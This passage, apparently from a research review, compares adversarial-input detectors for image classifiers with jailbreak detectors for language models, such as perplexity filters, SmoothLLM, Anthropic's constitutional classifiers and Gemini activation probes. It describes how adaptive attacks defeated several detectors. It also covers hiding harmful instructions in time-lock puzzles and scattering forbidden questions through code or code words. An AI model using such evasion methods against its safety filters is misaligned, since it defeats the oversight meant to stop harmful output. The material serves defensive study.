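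|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5 | 20.5 | 49.4 |
| 0.03 | 13.2 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 72.4 | 61.2 |

As the attacker got better at passing the noise test, the gradient test caught more adversarial images. In the worst case, the combined detector caught 49% of them, or 26.4% at a false-positive rate of 10%. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case rates were 37.4% and 18.7%. The detector was also slow, taking about five seconds to check a clean image, mostly because of the gradient test.

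Tramèr and colleagues doubted the attack behind these numbers. It added up four losses, which are hard to minimise together. It also used a version of projected gradient descent that left out the standard operation of taking the gradient's sign, and the detector used the same version to count steps.

Their own attack avoids a combined loss by making a high-confidence adversarial image, then searching along the straight line between it and the original for a point that passes both tests. The search moves towards the original when a point resists noise but lies too deep in the wrong class, and back towards the adversarial image when a point is too sensitive to noise. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

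The two tests conflict less than they seem to, because an image can be stable under noise and still close to the boundary, as clean photographs are. A rough calculation shows how. Suppose the boundary is flat, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, and an image lies an L2 distance of 0.3 past the boundary. Only about one noisy copy in 740 would cross back, because nearly all the noise is in other directions. A gradient attack moves the image straight toward the boundary, so it needs an L2 change of only about 0.3. By comparison, changing each of 150,000 pixel values by 0.1 gives an L2 change of about 39.

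### A detector that partly held

Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had originally been tested against attackers who knew about the defence. One of them, asymmetrical adversarial training, remained partly effective. It trains a separate detector for each class on adversarial inputs. When the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat detector checks whether the image looks like a cat. The detectors need only black-box access to the classifier because they use just the image and the classifier's label.

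The attack in the original test raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and kept the attack's best result. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the share of CIFAR-10 images that withstood the attack fell from 30% to 11%.

A second version has no separate classifier and takes the label from the detector with the highest score. Its share fell from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. Doubling the attack's steps and restarting it ten times lowered the results by only one more percentage point, so Tramèr and colleagues think a much stronger attack is unlikely.

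### How to tell whether an attack was strong enough

A failed attack can mean that the detector is strong or that the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, separate the two by planting an adversarial input and checking whether the attack finds one:

1. Take a clean image and make about a thousand copies with small random changes, plus one copy at the edge of the permitted distance that the detector passes.
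2. Keep all the classifier's layers except the last, and train a new last layer that separates the edge copy from the others.
3. Run the attack on this new two-class classifier. The edge copy is a valid adversarial input, so a sound attack should succeed.

An attack that ignores the detector could pass this test if the detector rarely flags anything. A second test therefore plants an input that the detector flags and requires the attack to find a flagged input. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both tests.

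Zimmermann and colleagues applied their method to the attacks originally used to evaluate thirteen published defences, three of them detectors, and required a success rate of 95%. The attacks on eleven of the defences fell short. One of these was the attack on ML-LOO, the feature-space detector that measures the spread of attributions. It scored 26% on the first test and 63% on the second because it targeted only the classifier. Under that attack, 99% of images remained robust, but a new attack that also matched the features of a clean image reduced this to below 12%.

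Passing the tests does not prove that an attack is strong enough. The other two evaluations were also flawed but passed, one because it used a working attack with the wrong labels.

### Language models that break defences

Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence have so far needed a specialist to study each one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this work. A model receives a defence's paper and code and must produce images that defeat the defence. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from research code and 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as exercises for students.

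In the version of March 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that the best agent broke 21% of the research defences. The scores in the conference version from later that year are higher:

| Attacker | Exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two single models did about equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. Much of the difficulty seems to come from working with untidy code. Carlini and colleagues themselves could run the defences from only 46 of 211 selected papers. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

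The 37% figure covers other defences in the benchmark as well as detectors. Some implementations are simplified or use poor settings, so a successful attack doesn't conclusively break the published method. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could evaluate every defence properly. The benchmark doesn't refute this, but it weakens the assumption that only a few experts can mount an attack that takes the defence into account.

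### Has either kind of access held up better?

The published results don't favour either kind of access. Independent attackers have defeated black-box detectors such as feature squeezing and *The Odds are Odd*, and feature-space detectors such as kernel density and ML-LOO. The two partial exceptions are split as well. Dropout uncertainty needs access to the network's interior, while asymmetrical adversarial training needs only images and labels. (Attackers adapted to query-log detectors too, by learning from refusals.)

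How strong a detector appears has depended more on who ran the attack than on what the detector reads. ML-LOO, the honeypot detector, and the detector from Yu and colleagues all looked far stronger in their designers' tests than under independent attack. Results from a designer's tests are therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the detector would do.

The attacks described earlier on two 2025 detectors, the black-box Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID) and the feature-space detector RLT, take the detector into account and mostly succeed. Both tests are therefore credible enough to show a serious weakness.

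The PID and RLT results are less convincing as evidence of how well detection holds up when the attacker knows the detector. The attack on RLT used the kind of weighted sum that Bryniarski and colleagues found unreliable, so a better attack might succeed more often. We also can't use the results to rank the two detectors, because PID's is an AUC and RLT's is the share of attacks that failed.

Another approach is to train the detector from the start against attackers who know how it works. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), the attacker changes the image to increase the detector's error, and the defender adjusts the detector to reduce it. Metzen and colleagues tried something similar in 2017, but their type of detector still failed. Asymmetrical adversarial training also works this way and did better. The outcome depends on the attack used in training, since there is no reason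 to expect a detector trained on weak attacks to withstand strong ones.

*GradID* (2025) also measures intrinsic dimensionality, but on the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's parameters instead of on activations. An attacker who knows the detector would have to compute how each pixel affects those gradients, which takes more work than an ordinary attack. Extra work of this kind has rarely stopped attackers, who often found a simpler loss that avoided the difficult part of the detector.

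## Is detection easier in principle than correct classification?

Detection has proved difficult in practice, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an altered image, while a robust classifier has to recover the right label. *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021) notes that attackers who know about the detector have broken most detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If we ignore computing time, the option to reject inputs lets a system withstand changes at most about twice as large as it could without that option.

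### From a detector to a classifier

The proof treats the protected classifier and its detector as one system that answers each input with a label or a rejection. The system is robust on an image at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It labels the clean image correctly. Rejecting it counts as a failure, which rules out a detector that rejects everything.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered copy within distance ε.

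Suppose such a system exists. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that always answers and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all points within ε/2 of the input for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that point.
3. If no such point exists, return a random label.

For example, suppose the system is robust at ε = 8/255 on a dog photograph, and an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. If the system accepts the altered copy, it labels the copy "dog", because the copy is within 8/255 of the original. If the system rejects the copy, the search in step 2 must succeed, because the original is an accepted point within 4/255 of the copy. The search may find a different accepted point first, but that point is within 4/255 of the copy and therefore within 8/255 of the original,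 so the system labels it "dog" too.

If a pixel has a value of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale, the attacker can raise it to at most 104. The search around 104 covers 100 to 108, which includes the original value and stays within 8 of it.

The classifier is robust to perturbations half as large on every image where the system was robust. If the system is robust on 90% of images at 8/255, the classifier is robust on at least 90% at 4/255. Its accuracy on clean images is at least as high as the system's.

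Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message.

### Where the computing time goes

Only the search in step 2 takes a lot of computation. With 8-bit pixels and a limit of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidate images. That is too many to check, and no known faster method is guaranteed to find an accepted image for a neural network.

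A gradient-based search might often succeed, since any accepted point is enough. But an attacker could look for altered images on which that search fails, so the guarantee would be lost.

The construction uses a finished detector and needs no further training data. All the extra computing happens when the classifier answers a query.

### The reverse direction

Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at 4/255 can be turned into a detector robust at 8/255, again with a great deal of computation. The detector labels the input, searches within 4/255 of it for a point with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one.

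Suppose an attacker moves a dog photograph by 8/255 and the detector accepts the altered copy as a cat. The robust classifier must then label every point within 4/255 of the altered copy "cat", including the point halfway back to the original. But that halfway point is also within 4/255 of the original, where the robust classifier labels every point "dog", so the attack can't exist.

This direction lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, because the detector also rejects any clean image close to a point that the classifier labels differently. If the classifier is robust on 79% of images, the detector accepts and correctly labels only 79% of clean images.

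### A check on published claims

A classifier that takes longer than the age of the universe to answer has no practical use, but it helps in judging claims about detectors. Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% accuracy under attacks of up to 4/255, and the second is that a system with a detector is robust on 90% of images at 8/255. Specialists would doubt the first claim because the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first if computing time is ignored.

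He applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors. Few papers report how often the whole system fails, so he often had to bound it by adding up the possible errors:

failure rate ≤ false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean images

For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported error rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes of up to 4. These add up to 44%, so their system should be robust on at least 56% of images. The best known classifier was robust on 10% at half that distance.

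The table shows the results for seven detectors that have come up before. The claimed figures are lower bounds.

| Detector | Access | Dataset and limit | Claimed to hold on | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | Feature-space | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | Feature-space | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | Feature-space | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
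| NIC | Feature-space | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Noise and gradient tests (Yu and colleagues) | Gradients | ImageNet, L∞ of 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Feature squeezing | Black-box | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | Black-box | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claim implied a classifier more robust than any known. An earlier workshop version by Tramèr counted 10 of 13. The paper calls the implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, which fits most of them, but three of the 12 exceed the best known classifier by only 2 to 7 percentage points. The comparison classifiers date from 2021 or earlier, so a repeat of the check would need newer ones.

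Most of the 14 papers tested only attackers who did not know about the detector, but Tramèr reads their results as claims about every possible attack. The check therefore shows that the reported detection rates are very unlikely to hold against an attacker who knows about the detector, but it doesn't show that the reported rates are wrong.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. The detector from *The Odds are Odd* passed, even though an attack adapted to it had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

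The check can also show that a test allows unreasonably large changes. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues allowed L2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often substitute an image of another digit.

### How surprising would a slow robust classifier be?

The check depends on the assumption that unlimited computing time would not make robust classifiers easy to build, which the theorem doesn't prove. If it did make them easy to build, a strong detector could exist without implying anything remarkable.

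Tramèr argues that the bottleneck is more likely to be data than computing. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved for an artificial classification task that greater robustness requires more training data, however much computing is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images, so the difficulty is generalising to new ones. For some artificial tasks, robust classification is possible only with enormous amounts of computing. Tramèr doubts that this is true of photographs, since human vision handles small changes to them without needing that much computation.

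This is reasonable but not conclusive. It rests partly on the lack of any known way to improve robustness by using more compute on the same amount of data, and someone could still find one.

### Does it matter what the detector reads?

The theorem applies equally to black-box and feature-space detectors because its construction uses only the system's final output for each input. It covers detectors that read activations, since the classifier computes those activations from the same input. It also covers detectors that use a second model, such as PID.

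Access to activations may still make a good detector easier to build or reduce the compute it needs. But a claim that a feature-space detector withstands all attacks up to 8/255 on 90% of CIFAR-10 images deserves as much suspicion as the same claim about a black-box detector.

### Cases outside the theorem

Fast detectors may exist for tasks that have no fast robust classifier. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it would convert such a detector only into a slow classifier. Tramèr considers an efficient version of the conversion implausible, at least with this method. Proofs that robust classifiers are hard to compute therefore don't carry over to detectors.

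Limits that hold for any classifier, however slow, carry over to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved that, for some tasks, high accuracy on clean inputs rules out high robustness at distance ε. Tramèr extends this limit to detectors at distance ε/2, but his theorem supports the extension only at 2ε.

The theorem also doesn't cover detectors that log queries. Their output for an image depends on earlier queries, so the same image can pass one day and fail the next. The search in step 2 would look like an attack to such a detector.

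The proof also doesn't cover attacks that don't fit a distance measure. It works for any measure in which two steps of size ε/2 never add up to more than ε. Patch attacks, which replace a small area of the picture, break this rule if size means the side of the smallest square that contains all the changes. A 5 × 5 patch in the top left corner and another in the bottom right each have a side of 5, but together they span the whole image.

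### Certified detection

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed on a given input. The reverse construction needs this kind of proof because it has to determine whether any nearby point has a different label. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) uses a certificate as a detector. The method computes an outer bound on all the outputs the network could produce within the limit. If the label is the same everywhere inside the bound, the input can't be an altered copy of an image with a different label. The detector flags every other input, so it catches all attacks within the limit but also flags some clean images.

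*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler bound, interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each activation could take. Suppose two input values are both 0.50 and an attacker can change each by up to 0.03. If a neuron computes twice the first value minus the second, its output lies between 0.41 and 0.59. The next layer starts from these intervals, and the whole calculation takes about as long as two forward passes.

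The intervals grow too wide because the method bounds each value separately, without accounting for which values move together. If two neurons both copy the same input, their difference is always 0, but the method puts it between −0.06 and 0.06. Tighter methods split the problem at each neuron that might be on or off, which can produce 2ᴺ cases for *N* such neurons.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues train the classifier with an extra "abstain" class for adversarial inputs. The certificate must show that, at every point within the limit, each wrong class scores below either the true class or the abstain class. For example, if an attack on an image of a dog brings the "cat" score to 3 and the "dog" score down to 2, the system is still safe when "abstain" scores 4.

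These systems provide a test of the factor of two, because their robustness figures are proved. Tramèr compared this detector with a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020) on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's limit | Images certified with detection | Images certified by the classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The close match is consistent with the theorem, but two pairs of numbers from one detector and one classifier are weak evidence. The theorem is also less informative about certificates, because more computing time makes certification easier. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every point.

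Baharlouei and colleagues improved on the single abstain class by using several. Merging these classes into one would take an extra layer, which loosens the intervals. In a small example with 400 points, a network with two abstain classes left 13 points unverified, and an equivalent network with the extra layer left 21. Adding more classes didn't help at first, because the network sent nearly all adversarial inputs to a few of them. A penalty that spreads the inputs more evenly solved this and raised certified accuracy over that of a single class by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST.

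Access does matter here, because interval bounds require the network's weights and an abstain class requires retraining, so only the owner or somebody with a copy of the model can use them. Randomised smoothing needs only queries. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) describes how the defender classifies several noisy copies of the input and takes the majority label. This can certify an L2 distance within which the majority label stays the same, and a customer could reject inputs for which that distance is too short. But the guarantee covers the majority label, so the customer would have to use that label in place of the classifier's own answer.

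### When computing time counts

Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, for classification, detection is possible exactly when what they call mitigation is possible. Detection must flag any input that the classifier gets wrong, while mitigation must either return a correct label or flag the input. This equivalence doesn't require a computationally intensive search or a limit on the size of the change to the input.

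To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs it alongside the classifier and flags the input if the mitigator flags it or if the two labels differ. PID compares its two models in much the same way. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns the classifier's label together with the detector's flag. Because a mitigator may still flag inputs, this result doesn't provide a fast classifier that labels every input without flagging any, and Tramèr's question remains open.

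The equivalence fails for tasks with many correct answers, such as writing text, because two systems can disagree and both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser construct such a task, under cryptographic assumptions, where mitigation is possible but detection is not.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that a detector can fail because it has too little computing time. Their proof concerns filters that screen the prompts sent to a language model, and uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter with much less computing time can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

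The model in this proof is contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that black-box access to a model is not enough to make it safe. But the proof depends on the filter's limited computing time, so a copy of the weights would not help a filter that lacks the time to run them. A detector that reads activations while the model runs has an advantage, because the model has already done the slow computation and its activations may reveal the puzzle's solution. The theorem doesn't cover such a detector, nor does it guarantee that the solution would appear in a form the detector could recognise.

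## Does the same contrast appear in detectors for language-model prompts?

Detectors for language-model prompts divide in the same way. Some read only the model's input and output text, and others read its activations. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have found that the two kinds work best together.

### From altered images to forbidden requests

A language model generates text instead of choosing a label, and its developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is a prompt designed to make the model answer a request it should refuse.

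A language model reads text as discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't shift a value by a tiny amount such as 0.007. There is also no agreed measure of a small change to text, because adding one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a translation can keep the meaning even though every word changes. Attackers write many jailbreaks from scratch, so there is no original prompt to compare them with.

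Many of these detectors therefore look for a harmful request instead of signs of alteration. They should flag the request whether or not the attacker has disguised it. A false positive is a harmless prompt or conversation that the detector blocks.

### Perplexity filters

Some automated attacks add a string of gibberish to the prompt. One of them, GCG, uses a model's gradients to choose the tokens. A perplexity filter detects such strings by measuring how poorly a language model predicts the text. For *n* tokens *w*₁ to *wₙ*,

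perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln *P*(*wᵢ* | all earlier tokens) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a prompt has 80 such tokens followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a probability of 1/5,000 each. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 60, but the last 20 tokens have a perplexity of 5,000. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tests a filter that checks the prompt one window at a time.

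According to *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), defenders usually compute perplexity with a separate model, which makes the filter black-box. The protected model's owner may be able to obtain it with little extra computation, because the model already computes token probabilities.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that in Google's tests on Gemini, the perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but poorly against one that produces readable text. The filter can also raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, because they have high perplexity too.

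### Altered copies of the prompt

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fragility of gibberish strings. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and combines the results. The method closely resembles the noise tests for images, and *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Protections in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the idea to randomised smoothing.

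Suppose the changes disable an attack in each copy independently with probability 80%, and the defender follows the majority result from ten copies. The chance that six or more copies still produce a harmful answer is about 0.6%. If the changes disable the attack with probability only 20%, that chance is 97%. The method therefore depends on the attack being easy to disrupt, and it requires running the model ten times.

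Robey and colleagues report better protection than earlier methods against four attacks, including one in which a second language model writes the prompts, but with a small but noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that keep the prompt's meaning, and reports a better balance between protection and ordinary performance.

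### Anthropic's text classifiers

A third black-box method is to train a separate classifier on harmful and harmless text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the system that Anthropic built for its Claude models:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
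2. A language model writes prompts and answers of each kind.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and puts some of them into known jailbreak formats.
4. Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on the results. One classifies the prompt. The other scores the answer after every token and can stop it midway.

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained one, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's answer to count. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

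A later version raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It also refused 19 more of the 5,000 test conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Human attackers did not test this version in their 3,000 hours of attacks.

Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part in a public trial of the system in February 2025, and that four of them got answers to all eight questions, one by using a universal jailbreak.

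### Linear probes

The simplest detector that reads the model is a linear probe. It is a smaller relative of the subnetworks that Metzen and colleagues attached to image classifiers. From the activations φ at one token, it computes

probability of harm = σ(*w* · φ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

The builder fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. With activations of 3 and 1, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and *b* = −1, the sum is 1.0 and the probability is 73%.

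The probe scores every token, and its overall score depends heavily on how it combines them. If the ten tokens of a harmful passage in a 1,000-token prompt each score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.01. A moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token reaches 0.999 by the end of the passage.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers of several sizes, all trained on the same data about biological weapons. A probe with the moving average added almost nothing to the model's computation, and its performance fell between those of text classifiers that added about 2% and 9%. A probe that took the mean did worse than the smallest text classifier, which added 0.6%.

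Gradient-based scores also require an open model. One version calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make a compliant answer more likely, then compares that gradient with the gradients for known harmful prompts. This needs a backward pass, so it requires far more computation than a probe. None of the comparisons in this section include such a score.

### What changed when Anthropic added a probe

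The first system's two classifiers each saw only half of the conversation. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a piece of computer code, or have the model answer in innocent-sounding code words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three successive replacements:

- An exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt.
- A two-stage version screens everything with a smaller text classifier and sends about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
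- The final version screens everything with a linear probe on Claude's activations and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. For that traffic, the final score gives a weight of 0.55 to the probe and 0.45 to the text classifier.

The table compares them with Anthropic's reimplementation of the first system. A serious jailbreak gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

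| System | Compute, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks found | Attackers' queries | Refusals, ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

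The probe's clearest benefit is that it cut computation to about an eighth of what the previous version needed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the total is now roughly 1% on top of running the model. The total is low because a probe needs few operations. In the paper's example, which uses one openly available model, a probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small text classifier.

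The evidence on refusals is less favourable. Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% figure from 2025 as the baseline. The drop from the 0.073% in the table is only about a third, and both versions without a probe refused less often. The rates come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences may mean little.

The attacks also do not show that the probe made the system harder to break. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none almost half the time. But nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours, whereas experts outside the bounty programme had found some for the two-stage version.

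A separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges gives better evidence that the probe adds information. When every detector was set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats, the probe beat the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the larger one. Averaging the probe with the larger text classifier worked better than averaging the two text classifiers, because the probe's errors overlapped less with those of the text classifiers. The team chose the averaging weights using the test data, though equal weights did almost as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

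### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared these with Gemini models that they prompted to classify the same requests. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Weighted error |
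|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 10.6 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 10.6 | 3.71 |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8.63 |
| Team's selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.64 |

The weighted error covers nine tests and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

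The long prompts had up to about a million tokens, and the simple mean missed nearly every attack hidden in them. The moving average caught most of those attacks but flagged one in seven harmless long prompts. The selected probe scores overlapping windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score, much as the windowed perplexity filter does. It learns which tokens in each window to weight most. The team trained it only on short prompts because training another probe on long ones had cost 22 times as much.

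In the paper's main results, Flash and Pro did slightly better than every probe, although the paper claims at one point that one of its probes outperformed all the language models. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using Flash for the 8% of prompts about which the selected probe was least certain, and the probe for the rest, gave a lower error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

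The detectors in this comparison differ in training as well as access. The probes were trained on labelled cyberattack requests, while the Gemini classifiers had only a written instruction. Anthropic's comparisons isolate the effect of access better, because its probes and text classifiers were trained on largely the same examples.

### A comparison from outside the two companies

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. The probes were trained to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as those involving medical problems, rather than jailbreaks. The training examples were synthetic, and the tests used six other datasets.

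The probes performed about as well by AUC as text classifiers built from models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with roughly a millionth of the compute, though the largest prompted models did better. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text classifier caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but that a probe could be a good first filter.

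Adding just 32 examples from the kind of traffic the probe would face raised its AUC, and with more examples it overtook the best prompted model. Combining a probe with a text classifier again did better than either alone using the same amount of compute, even when the text classifier was the weaker of the two.

### Which findings carry over from images?

Detectors for language-model prompts show the same contrast in computation. Probes add almost none, while detectors that run the model on altered copies of a prompt multiply it. Reading activations also has the same limits, since customers of a hosted model can't use a probe and each new model needs a new one.

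A detector's access to the model's internal features is again a poor predictor of its accuracy. One linear probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, while another that read the same Gemini activations missed 2%. That gap is far larger than the one between the best probes and the best text classifiers. The language-model studies also provide direct evidence that the two kinds of detector make different mistakes. The image studies provide little evidence of this because they mostly tested which detector performed better.

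Against attackers who know about them, all these detectors can make an attack take more work, but none reliably stops it.

It remains unclear whether reading activations makes a detector harder to evade. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that a probe could be weaker under direct attack, partly because it is part of the model being attacked. Attackers who had access to gradients learned to make adversarial inputs to image classifiers that produced activations like those of clean inputs. The people who attacked Anthropic's system could only send prompts, so their results don't show whether a probe would withstand an attacker who has the weights of both the model and the probe.

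The comparisons also leave out detectors fitted only to harmless data, such as the Mahalanobis distance without tuned layer weights. Every probe they include was trained on harmful examples as well. Tramèr's theorem has no obvious counterpart for jailbreaks, because it requires a distance within which the right answer stays the same. Counting changed words would give a distance, but changing a single word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.
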